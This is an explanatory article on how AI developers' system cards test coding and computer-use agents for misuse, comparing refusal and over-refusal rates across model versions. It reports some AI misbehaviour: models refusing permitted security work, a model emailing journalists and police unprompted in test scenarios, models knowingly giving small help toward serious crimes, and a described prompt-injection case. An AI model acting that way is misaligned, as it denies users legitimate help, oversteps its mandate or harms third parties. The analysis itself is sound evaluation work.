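# Agentic misuse evaluations in frontier developers' system cards

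## What system cards test when they test agentic misuse

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model or product to report its capabilities, safety tests and protections. Google calls these documents model cards. They vary widely in length. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) is five pages long, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190.

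Developers write their own system cards and run most of the tests in them. Anthropic states that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, with some contributions from outside testers. A card is therefore first-hand evidence from an interested party, and outsiders have begun to read cards with that in mind. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not the models themselves.

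Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report covering all its models. It can also correct a card after publication, as it did in September 2025, when it fixed wrong evaluation figures in its May *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and may do so in a system card or model card. Most agentic misuse tests, however, cover more ordinary harms, such as fraud, spam and spyware.

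### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a mouse and keyboard, whereas a chatbot takes a message and returns text. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) includes a harmless demonstration in which the user asks the agent to collect the details of pets living in California from a sign-up page, add them as guests in a spa's customer database, and book a follow-up visit with a named specialist for any time after 8 a.m. on October 10.

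The agent works through this task in a loop, whereas a chatbot could only explain how to do it. Software around the model sends it the request, a screenshot of the browser and a history of recent actions. The model uses these to form a plan, which here would begin with reading the sign-up page. It then returns a tool call, which is a short structured instruction to click at some point or type some text. Ordinary code on the application's side carries out the action and sends back the page's current address and a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose the next step. Once the list of pets is in view, the next call might scroll down for the remaining entries, and a later one might open the spa's database and fill in the first field. The loop runs until the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety response ends it.

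Google's newer models return a stated reason with each action, according to *Computer use*, Google's guide for developers. The response may also include a safety decision that allows the action, requires the user's approval or blocks it. A coding agent runs much the same loop with shell commands and file edits instead of clicks.

The agent loop makes refusals harder to test. A chatbot gives one answer to a harmful message, but an agent's run may contain dozens of steps, many of them innocuous on their own, and the model can stop at any of them.

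### The products that prompted the tests

In October 2024, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, to a limited group of users and published its *Operator System Card* (2025). Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read, write and run code in a user's project, also spread that year. By May 2025, Anthropic was testing for malicious coding as well as malicious computer use.

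OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combines Operator's browser with deep research, the company's tool for long multi-step research, and adds a terminal and access to the user's data in services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives household and office tasks as examples, such as buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four or briefing the user on upcoming client meetings. Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to developers on October 7, 2025, mainly for work in web browsers.

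Since then, the distinction between agent products and general models has become less clear. Quiros (2026) announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that computer use had moved from a standalone model into Google's main Flash model. The Opus 5 card likewise covers a general-purpose model, and its chapter on agentic safety comes between chapters on harmful chat requests and on alignment.

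### Misuse, prompt injection and the model's own acts

Agentic misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses an agent to carry out a harmful or prohibited task. For example, a user might tell an agent with access to an email account to send fraudulent messages to a list of pensioners.

Suppose instead that the user wants an honest summary of the inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward the company's internal messages to a stranger. In this attack, called prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the user is a victim.

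An agent can also do harm that nobody requested. Anthropic's May 2025 system card describes test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4, faced with serious wrongdoing by its users and told to take initiative, sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement without being asked to.

This section covers misuse by the user. Developers discuss this risk alongside others, such as model mistakes and prompt injection, but categorize them differently, so results under a "misuse" heading may not concern users. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the model or the website was "misaligned", and the model category consisted largely of mistakes such as buying the wrong product. Google DeepMind's model card put prompt injection under "intentional adversarial misuse", although the company's launch post of the same day listed user misuse and prompt injection as separate risks.

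One type of misuse test resembles a test for prompt injection. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), some prompts ask for an innocent-sounding change, such as better error handling, to a file that contains malicious code. As with prompt injection, the danger lies in content the agent reads. But the case counts as misuse because the file contains no instructions to the agent, and the request to improve the malware comes from the user.

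### A misuse test from start to finish

A test needs a policy that defines what the model should refuse. Anthropic relies on its Usage Policy, a public list of prohibited uses. OpenAI has similar policies and wrote further rules for its agents. For Operator, OpenAI examined users' goals and the actions that lead to them, and ranked both by potential harm and by how easily someone could reverse the outcome. Operator needed the user's confirmation to complete a purchase and was not allowed to trade stocks. The rules for ChatGPT agent required the model to decline gambling and transfers between financial accounts.

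A model passes the test by declining to move a user's own money, even though such transfers are legal and usually innocent. "Harmful" in these results often means "prohibited by this developer in this product", so two developers' rates may measure how well models follow different rules.

The developer builds a set of tasks from the policy. For Claude Code, Anthropic used 61 prompts that the model should refuse, including requests for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent, and 61 that it should help with. A separate set of 112 computer-use tasks covered surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. Tasks can also come from real events. In 2025, Anthropic combined scenarios written by people with modified versions of harm that its monitoring had caught. Developers can also vary when a harmful request appears. OpenAI put some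 of the harmful requests to Operator at the start of the conversation and others midway through, which shows whether the model still refuses once a conversation is under way.

The model then needs a harness, the software that gives it its tools, instructions and test environment. For the coding tests in the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic supplied Claude Code's standard commands for running shell instructions and for reading and editing files. The Opus 5 computer-use tasks ran in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems. Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. Operator had access to the live internet, so OpenAI advised its red teamers, the people it engaged to attack the system, to avoid requests that could cause real harm. Some built mock websites and mailboxes instead, and OpenAI acknowledged that the findings might miss the worst cases. AgentHarm, a public benchmark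 from October 2024, avoids this problem by using simulated tools.

Testers decide before each test which safeguards to switch on. These are protections added around the model, such as system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request), classifiers that screen for abuse, monitoring and account bans. Anthropic ran the Claude Code test on Sonnet 4.5 first without safeguards, then with two that it used in the released product: a system prompt with guidance on recognizing defensive work, and a reminder, attached whenever the model read a file, to check whether the file was malicious. For Opus 5, it ran the test with the Claude Code system prompt on and additional safeguards off. The rate measured with safeguards is closer to what a customer would encounter, because the rate without them describes only the trained model. Developers also test helpful-only models, which are versions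 with reduced harmlessness training, to learn what a model could do if it did not refuse.

Anthropic ran each of the 122 Claude Code prompts ten times, because a model's output varies from run to run and it may decline a request once and comply the next time. This produced 1,220 runs, of which 610 were malicious. The average refusal rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. If the model complied in 10 of the 610 malicious runs, the refusal rate would be 98.4 percent whether it complied with one prompt all ten times or with ten prompts once each. In the second case, a user who kept retrying could get help with ten harmful tasks instead of one.

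A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each response counts as refusal or compliance. In its ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI describes using language models to grade the chat tests. In May 2025 Anthropic used an automatic grader for clear-cut chat prompts and human raters for ambiguous ones. Anthropic does not specify the grader for the coding and computer-use refusal tests on Opus 5. Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because they can complete part of a harmful task before refusing. For example, a model might look up a stranger's address and workplace, then decline to assemble them into a profile.

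The result is usually a percentage. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests or runs in which the model declines, and a higher rate is safer. The compliance rate is the share in which it helps; xAI, the developer of the Grok models, calls this the answer rate. If the grader counts every run as either a refusal or compliance, the two rates add up to 100 percent.

Other labels are easier to misread. OpenAI's metric "not_unsafe" counts every response that is not unsafe under its policy, including harmless replies that aren't refusals. The "safety score" for coding that Anthropic published in May 2025 averaged three evaluations, one with 150 clearly prohibited problems and two with 50 borderline harmful and non-harmful requests each. The score therefore combined how readily the model refused with how well calibrated it was on harder cases.

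### Why a refusal rate needs a second number

A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so developers also include dual-use requests, which are sensitive but have legitimate uses and are permitted by the policy. The standard example is testing one's own website for weaknesses; another is writing a report on how a piece of malware behaves. OpenAI's Operator card has a separate metric for over-refusal, which means declining permitted requests. For the Claude Code tests, Anthropic instead reports the share of permitted requests in which the model helps.

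An invented example shows how much depends on this. Agent A refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and 60 percent of permitted ones. Agent B refuses 94 percent of harmful requests and 2 percent of permitted ones. On refusal rate alone, A looks safer. Now let each of them receive 10,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmful requests that get help | Permitted requests turned away |
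|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 5,940 |
| Agent B | 6 | 198 |

Agent A stops four more harmful requests but also turns away 5,742 more people with legitimate work, some of whom are presumably trying to fix the weaknesses that the other users want to exploit. This isn't worthwhile if the four requests are for spam, but it may be if one of them is for ransomware aimed at a hospital. Neither percentage reflects how harmful the requests are.

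## Refusal tests for coding agents

Since May 2025 Anthropic has published results on malicious coding requests in three forms: a score averaged over several tests, a test that separates open requests for malware from disguised ones, and a test with 61 malicious and 61 permitted prompts. Refusal rates range from 52 to 100 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both the lowest and the highest rate, depending on how openly the request showed its purpose and which safeguards were on, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was designed. Anthropic tested only its own models, so the results don't show how often other coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, refuse malicious requests.

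### The averaged score of May 2025

The "safety score" in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged results on 150 prohibited requests and two sets of 50 borderline ones. Anthropic gave each model the coding tools from its capability tests. Without safeguards, Opus 4 scored 88 percent, Sonnet 4 scored 90 percent, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 85 percent.

Very different models could have the same average. If the three groups counted equally, a model would average 88 percent if it handled every prohibited request correctly and scored 82 percent on each borderline group. It would also average 88 percent if it scored 100 percent on both borderline groups but only 64 percent on the prohibited one, failing on 54 of the 150 requests that matter most. Equal weights would also give the prohibited requests only a third of the score, although they make up three-fifths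 of the problems.

The average also doesn't show which kind of error a model made, because needlessly refusing a borderline request presumably lowered the score just as a harmful answer did. Sonnet 4 may have scored two points higher than Opus 4 because it helped with less malware, or because it refused fewer legitimate requests.

It is also unclear exactly what the test measures. Anthropic describes it as a test of the model's "willingness and capability" to comply, but the card gives no rule for scoring a model that agrees to write malware and produces code that doesn't run. If broken malware counted as safe, a weaker model would seem less willing to comply than it is, and scores could fall as models improved at programming, even if their willingness hadn't changed.

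In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 scored 89.3 percent on the 150 prohibited requests alone. If the same was true in May, Sonnet 4 must have averaged about 90 percent on the borderline groups, so its overall average was close to its scores on both kinds of request. The September table covers only the two Sonnet models, so Opus 4's average can't be broken down in the same way.

Anthropic reported that both new models scored "close to 100%" with safeguards on, but gave no exact figure. It attributed the improvement to measures including harmlessness training, steering and detection after release. The inclusion of harmlessness training is puzzling because it is part of the model and should already have counted in the score without safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that it had tested extensively for any increase in over-refusal, but gave no figure for that either.

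### The 150 prohibited requests on their own

Anthropic repeated the test for the Sonnet 4.5 card in September 2025 and reported the result for the 150 prohibited requests separately. Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7 percent, failing on 2 requests, while Sonnet 4 scored 89.3 percent, failing on 16. Both ran without additional safeguards, so the difference comes from the models themselves, and Anthropic attributes it to better safety training.

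This result is much clearer than the averaged score, but 2 failures in 150 leave the next model almost no room to improve, and clearly prohibited requests are the easiest kind to recognize. A second test in the same card gives a different picture from this figure, which on its own suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had nearly stopped helping with malicious code.

### Overt and covert requests in Claude Code

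The second test placed the model inside Claude Code, and Anthropic divided the requests into three cases.

In the overt case, the user states the harmful purpose, for example by asking for a script that encrypts all files and demands payment. In the covert case, the user asks for routine maintenance on a file with an ordinary name, and it is recognizable as malware only from its contents. In the dual-use case, the files are similarly malicious, but the user wants something defensive, so the model should help.

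The covert case is harder because the user's message gives no sign of misuse. The model has to open the file, recognize what the code does, and then abandon a task it has already started.

Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.56 percent of the overt requests, in which users stated what they wanted, up from 80.00 percent for Sonnet 4. But it was much worse at recognizing malware in the covert requests, which asked it to tidy up the code. It refused 52.42 percent of these, down from 77.00 percent for Sonnet 4, so it helped in almost half of the covert runs, about twice as often as Sonnet 4.

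The dual-use results suggest why Sonnet 4.5 was more willing than Sonnet 4 to help in the covert case. Sonnet 4.5 helped with 87.00 percent of the defensive requests and Sonnet 4 with 54.33 percent. Since the covert and dual-use sets contain similar files, Sonnet 4 seems to have been wary of malicious code whatever the user wanted done with it. This helped it refuse covert requests but made it a poor assistant for someone investigating an infection. Some of Sonnet 4.5's willingness was probably intended, since Anthropic wrote in the same card that it wanted models to strengthen defenders and that many defensive tasks closely resemble or match what attackers need.

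It would be wrong to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 simply had worse judgment. One can subtract the share of defensive requests on which a model failed to help from the share of covert requests it refused, which gives a rough measure of how well it separated the two. Sonnet 4 comes out at 31 points and Sonnet 4.5 at 39. The newer model distinguished the cases slightly better, but it started from a much stronger tendency to help. (The measure is rough because a model can fail to help without refusing.)

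Anthropic then repeated the test with two Claude Code safeguards turned on. These were the file-reading reminder and the system prompt, which told the model to recognize defensive uses but not to improve malicious code. Sonnet 4.5 refused 100 percent of the overt requests and 96.31 percent of the covert ones, while Sonnet 4 refused 98.89 and 95.33 percent.

For disguised requests, most of Sonnet 4.5's protection came from the text that Claude Code supplied to the model. With these two safeguards, compliance fell from 47.58 percent to 3.69 percent, a reduction of about nine-tenths. Training alone had already led the model to refuse most overt requests.

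A company that builds its own coding agent on Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API, rather than using Claude Code, writes its own system prompt. Unless the company adds something equivalent to the two safeguards, the 52 percent figure probably describes its product better than the 96 percent one. Anthropic also monitors for malicious coding and acts against accounts, but monitoring may catch misuse only after the agent has done some of the work.

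The safeguards also raised the success rate on defensive requests, from 87.00 to 91.64 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 54.33 to 79.33 percent for Sonnet 4. The system prompt made the same distinction as the test, between studying malicious code and improving it, and the reminder appeared when the model had the evidence in front of it. A general instruction to be careful, by contrast, would be expected to increase refusals in every category.

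Anthropic wrote both the instructions and the test, and the two match closely, so the score with safeguards partly measures how well the model follows a rule that fits the test. It doesn't show how the model would handle malicious code that it fails to recognize even after looking for it. Because Anthropic switched both safeguards on together, the results also can't show whether the system prompt or the reminder had the larger effect.

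The card doesn't give the number of prompts in each case. The overt percentages for both models, with and without safeguards, all fit a total of 90 runs, and no smaller total can produce 98.89 percent. If 90 is right, Sonnet 4.5's perfect score is only one run better than Sonnet 4's. The fall to 52 percent in the covert case is far too large to dismiss as a difference of one run.

The card's cyber capability tests also show how much refusals depend on signs of intent. Sonnet 4.5 was given standard penetration-testing tools and asked to break into practice systems. Anthropic monitored for refusals and found that they did not reduce the model's performance. Complying was right because these were exercises, but the techniques overlap with those of real attacks. The overt refusal rate therefore mainly describes how the model responds to users who say they mean harm.

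### The test of 2026

Anthropic kept both the 150-request test and the Claude Code test in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6. By the time the Opus 5 card came out in July 2026, Anthropic had removed the 150-request test from the chapter on agentic safety and changed the form of the Claude Code test.

In one refusal test for coding agents, Anthropic runs 61 malicious and 61 permitted cybersecurity prompts ten times each. The malicious prompts include requests for code that floods a website with traffic until it fails. The permitted ones include requests to map a network and to analyze the output of a penetration test.

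Three changes separate this version from the one in the Sonnet 4.5 card:

- Anthropic no longer reports overt and covert requests separately, and its description of the malicious prompts doesn't mention innocent-sounding requests about malicious files. The 52 percent result, the worst of 2025, therefore has no published successor in the Opus 5 card.
- The permitted category is wider. It used to consist of defensive work on malicious files, and it now includes ordinary security tasks that involve no malware at all, as well as some that Anthropic calls benign.
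- The Claude Code system prompt is on and additional safeguards are off, whereas the 2025 test ran with no safeguards or with both. Anthropic doesn't say whether the file-reading reminder now counts as an additional safeguard.

In the Opus 5 card, the models refused malicious requests at similar rates. Opus 5 refused 89.00 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 (card dated May 28, 2026) 89.42 percent, Claude Mythos 5 90.25 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 92.37 percent. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each helped with 99.82 percent of permitted requests and Mythos 5 with 99.64 percent, but Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.55 percent.

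There is no refusal rate for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same class as Mythos 5, only a ranking. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 card places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. This comparison appears under a heading about vulnerability to malicious attacks, which may refer to prompt injection rather than refusals, so it is weak evidence about misuse.

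These rates are lower than the 96 to 100 percent that Sonnet 4.5 achieved with safeguards in 2025, but the comparison isn't sound because the prompts are different and the 2026 setting may include only one of the two earlier safeguards. A newer model might also be more willing to help, as Sonnet 4.5 was in the covert case, but no published test separates this effect from the changes in test design.

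An 11 percent failure rate still matters if a user is persistent. If Opus 5 had an 11 percent chance of helping with every malicious prompt, independently on each attempt, someone who tried ten times would get help at least once about 69 percent of the time. Anthropic published only the average, so readers can't tell from the card whether either assumption holds.

Each category has 610 runs, but none of the eight rates in the July table matches a whole number of runs out of 610. For example, 542 refusals would give 88.85 percent and 543 would give 89.02 percent, so no count gives 89.00 percent. Some runs may have failed and been excluded, or Anthropic may have calculated the average differently. The effect is probably small, but reporting the rates to two decimal places suggests more precision than the test supports.

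### What Sonnet 5 gained and lost by refusing more

Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate in the July table and by far the lowest rate of help with permitted requests. Anthropic had reported the same pattern at the model's release. The Sonnet 5 card called the Claude Code results "more mixed" than the others because the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. This wording suggests that Sonnet 5 mostly failed to help with permitted requests because it refused them, not because it lacked skill.

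In the July figures, Sonnet 5 refused about 20 more of the 610 malicious runs than Opus 5 did, but failed to help in about 50 more of the equal number of permitted runs. This looks like a poor tradeoff, especially since real users presumably send far more permitted requests than malicious ones. If 100 requests in every 10,000 were malicious, Sonnet 5 would stop three more of them than Opus 5 and fail to help with about 820 more permitted requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether malicious users could easily have got the same help elsewhere, which the test doesn't measure.

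Six weeks later, Sonnet 5's figures looked considerably better. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 had a refusal rate of 90.7 percent and a success rate of 96.9 percent on permitted requests. Opus 5 now had a refusal rate of only 83.6 percent and a success rate of 99.7 percent. The models were the same, but Anthropic re-scores older models when it updates a test.

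| Sonnet 5 compared with Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra malicious requests refused, per 100 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Extra permitted requests without help, per 100 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Permitted requests lost for each malicious one stopped, if 1 in 100 is malicious | about 240 | about 40 |

In both the July and September tables, Sonnet 5 refuses more harmful requests and more legitimate ones than Opus 5. In July, it refuses too many legitimate requests and only slightly more harmful ones. In September, it refuses noticeably more harmful requests, with a moderate increase in refusals of legitimate ones. The tables differ by a factor of six on how many more legitimate requests Sonnet 5 refuses in exchange for refusing more harmful ones, so they give customers little basis for choosing between the models on refusals.

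Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different protections. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Anthropic acknowledges that they will also block some benign and borderline uses, and that they trigger more often than those on Opus 5, although less often by mistake than those on Claude Fable 5 at its launch. The coding test ran without these classifiers, so the model's 98.4 percent success rate on permitted requests is probably higher than what a Fable 5.1 user doing security work would experience.

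The classifiers also limit what a malicious user can get, so the refusal rate probably understates the protection in the finished product. But Anthropic routes some blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that responds in Fable 5.1's place, and what the user receives then depends on what Opus 4.8 refuses.

Anthropic has also begun to make refusals depend on who is asking. It offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organizations, and it planned to relax the cyber safeguards for those who pass its verification program. A company could then accept more over-refusal in the general version, because professional defenders would have another way to get help. This works only for defenders who apply and qualify. The permitted half of the Claude Code test can't measure how well the arrangement works, because that half uses a single set of prompts with no information about the user's status.

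### The autumn 2026 models

Anthropic (2026) gave figures for its newest models in its *Transparency Hub*, a site that summarizes the system cards. On the same 61 malicious prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 percent, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2 percent. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5 percent, slightly less than the 90.3 percent in its system card a month earlier.

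Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October, is the best evidence that a developer can improve both halves of the test at once. Its predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused 66.6 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 88.7 percent of the permitted ones. The new model refused 84.3 percent and helped with 98.9 percent. The number of failed runs fell from 204 to 96 on malicious requests and from 69 to 7 on permitted ones. Haiku 4.5 was bad at telling the two kinds of request apart, so it refused a lot of legitimate work without being especially resistant to malware requests.

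The following table gives the results in order of publication. "System prompt" means the one for Claude Code.

| Published | Model | Task set | Safeguards | Refusal rate or safety score | Permitted requests helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | 150 prohibited and two sets of 50 borderline, averaged | Off | 88% | Part of the score |
| May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Same | Off | 90% | Part of the score |
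| May 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | Same | Off | 85% | Part of the score |
| May 2025 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Same | On | "Close to 100%" | Part of the score |
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 150 prohibited | Off | 98.7% | None in the set |
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 150 prohibited | Off | 89.3% | None in the set |
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code, three cases | Off | Overt 95.56%, covert 52.42% | 87.00% |
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Claude Code, three cases | Off | Overt 80.00%, covert 77.00% | 54.33% |
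| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code, three cases | System prompt and file reminder | Overt 100%, covert 96.31% | 91.64% |
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4 | Claude Code, three cases | System prompt and file reminder | Overt 98.89%, covert 95.33% | 79.33% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 61 malicious, 61 permitted, ten runs each | System prompt | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Same | System prompt | 92.37% | 91.55% |
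| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | Same | System prompt | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same | System prompt | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Sept. 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Same | System prompt | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Sept. 2026 | Opus 5 | Same | System prompt | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sept. 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Same | System prompt | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Sept. 2026 | Mythos 5 | Same | System prompt | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Oct. 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Same | Extra product safeguards off | 84.3% | 98.9% |
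| Oct. 2026 | Haiku 4.5 | Same | Extra product safeguards off | 66.6% | 88.7% |
| Oct. 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | Same | Extra product safeguards off | 85.2% | Not in the summary |
| Oct. 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Same | Extra product safeguards off | 81.0% | Not in the summary |
| Oct. 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Same | Extra product safeguards off | 88.5% | Not in the summary |

Of the four newest models in the October comparison, Opus 5.5 refused the fewest malicious requests, with no refusal in about 116 of 610 runs. Anthropic calls it the most capable model it has released for general use, so this result deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. A refusal rate counts each of those runs the same as one from Haiku 5.5, although code from the stronger model is more likely to work. The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic also graded what the model produced in those runs, since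 some may have ended in a harmless fragment and others in a finished tool.

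## Refusal tests for agents that operate a browser or computer

Someone who can't program can still misuse an agent that clicks and types, for example to collect strangers' personal details or flood a shop with fake reviews. Anthropic has run a set of 112 such tasks on its models since November 2025. Refusal rates range from 58.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a re-test, to 93.75 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's browser agents refused 89 to 100 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's own sets, which cover different requests under different rules. Google DeepMind published no refusal rate for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all of these figures are for the model alone, without the further protections that all three companies put around it.

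### Tests without a published rate

Anthropic first offered computer use in October 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic reported, without giving figures, that its new models engaged more deeply with nuanced scenarios than those earlier models and sometimes looked for a legitimate justification for a malicious request.

Explaining away warning signs is a different failure from missing them. Suppose a user asks an agent to work out when a former partner leaves for work each morning. One model might treat this as an ordinary scheduling question. Another might recognize the danger, assume the user needs to serve court papers, and continue. Better reasoning doesn't obviously fix the second problem, because it also produces more plausible justifications for complying. Developers also can't simply train a model to assume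 bad intent, since journalists and private investigators make very similar requests.

In the May test, Anthropic looked at whether the model would carry out a harmful task, how it did so, and how efficiently it worked. Efficiency matters because a fraudster can already send emails by hand, so an agent mainly adds speed and volume. An agent that needs an hour for each message adds little, even when it complies.

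Anthropic gave no figures for any of this, although the same chapter reports scores for prompt injection on about 600 scenarios. It responded with harmlessness training, new computer-use instructions that emphasized appropriate use, and more monitoring. After release, it could add a system prompt for an abusive account, remove the account's computer functions, or ban the account or its whole organization. Without figures, readers can't tell how often the models talked themselves into helping, or whether the safeguards made this less common.

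### How the 112-task test works

For the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic updated the May test, expanded it to 112 tasks and began to publish a refusal rate. The three areas follow Anthropic's guidance on how its Usage Policy applies to agents, and the card gives one example task for each:

- For surveillance and unauthorized data collection, the user wants a list of forum members who have written about their gambling addiction, as targets for a marketing campaign.
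- For harmful content, the user wants an extortion email that threatens to release compromising photos.
- For scaled abuse, the user wants a script that makes a web page look busier than it is by inflating its count of current visitors.

These tasks differ a lot in how easy they are to recognize and in how much harm they do. The extortion email is plainly a crime, and a chatbot could write it just as well. The visitor counter is a dishonest sales trick that looks like routine web automation. In the gambling example, every step is harmless (reading a forum, copying names), and only the stated purpose makes the task harmful. All three count equally in the refusal rate, so a model that failed only on tasks like the visitor counter would get the same score as one that failed equally often on extortion.

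The model works with graphical tools and a command line in a sandbox without internet access. In this setting, it's easy to see whether the model refuses the opening request, but harder to learn whether it would stop halfway through a task on a real forum, after reading what people there had written.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran each task twice, once with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and once without, for a total of 224 attempts per model. The cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 report rates averaged over both modes for Opus and Sonnet models, but rates from only the extended-thinking runs for Mythos models.

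An average can hide a large difference between the modes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 83.03 percent in the November report and 86.08 percent in the February one. If the November figure came from one mode, and nothing else changed, the other mode must have refused about 89 percent. In the weaker mode, a customer's agent would then fail to refuse about 17 percent of harmful tasks, not 14. Because of the averages, the comparison between a Mythos model and an Opus or Sonnet model also isn't quite like for like.

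Three other features of the test affect how much weight its results can bear.

Sample size is one source of uncertainty in these results. If the 112 tasks were a random sample of harmful requests, a measured rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Anthropic's tables highlight the best score in each column, with a note that the highlighting ignores the margin of error, but they don't give the margin.

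The number of attempts also differs. Anthropic runs each Claude Code prompt ten times, but the February report has only one attempt per task in each mode. Its results therefore can't show whether the model helps with a task always or only occasionally.

The test also has no published set of permitted tasks, so a model could raise its score by refusing anything that involves personal data or bulk actions.

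### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 88.39 percent of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 83.03 percent, Haiku 4.5 72.32 percent, and Opus 4.1 66.96 percent. The gap between the two Opus models is too large to be noise. The percentages are consistent with one attempt per task, in which case Opus 4.1 failed to refuse 37 tasks and Opus 4.5 failed to refuse 13.

Anthropic found the most significant improvement in harmful content, where Opus 4.1 engaged with 13 tasks and Opus 4.5 with 4. That accounts for 9 of the 24 tasks that separate the models, so the other 15 must come from surveillance and scaled abuse. Opus 4.5 was better across most of the test. For instance, it refused to automate negative product reviews, produce an invoice in a known company's style, or build pages that imitate existing websites. These requests contain no offensive language, so the model has to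 recognize that the user means to deceive someone.

Claude Opus 4.6 made no measurable progress over Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported refusal rates of 88.34 percent for Opus 4.6 and 88.39 percent for Opus 4.5, a difference smaller than one attempt out of 224 (0.45 points). Anthropic highlighted Opus 4.6's refusals of surveillance and scaled abuse, including requests to mass-like videos and to post invented customer testimonials. It gave no counts by area, so the model may have improved in those areas and worsened by an equal amount on harmful content.

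Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reports that in newly developed tests, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were unusually susceptible to misuse when they worked through a graphical interface. In some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help with efforts toward chemical weapons and other very serious crimes. Anthropic's summary gives no frequency for these failures. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model that usually refuses to post fake reviews will be at least as reliable when the stakes are higher. The 112 tasks mostly concern everyday abuse, so their 88 percent average can't reveal a rare failure on something much worse.

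Anthropic's mid-2026 card for Sonnet 5 reports almost no change from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the computer tasks, where the score went from 84.82 to 84.68 percent. The refusal rate on malicious coding requests rose from 76.60 to 92.37 percent between the same two models. Sonnet 5 became more cautious about malware without becoming more cautious about surveillance or spam, so a good result on one kind of agent is weak evidence about the other.

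The same card gives Mythos Preview a refusal rate of 93.75 percent on computer tasks, well above 85.71 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.70 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. It also gives Mythos Preview's coding refusal rate, 96.21 percent, which the Opus 5 card omits. But Mythos Preview helped with only 89.16 percent of the permitted coding requests, the lowest share in the table. Some of its high refusal rate on computer tasks may therefore reflect a general reluctance to help, but this can't be checked directly without permitted computer tasks.

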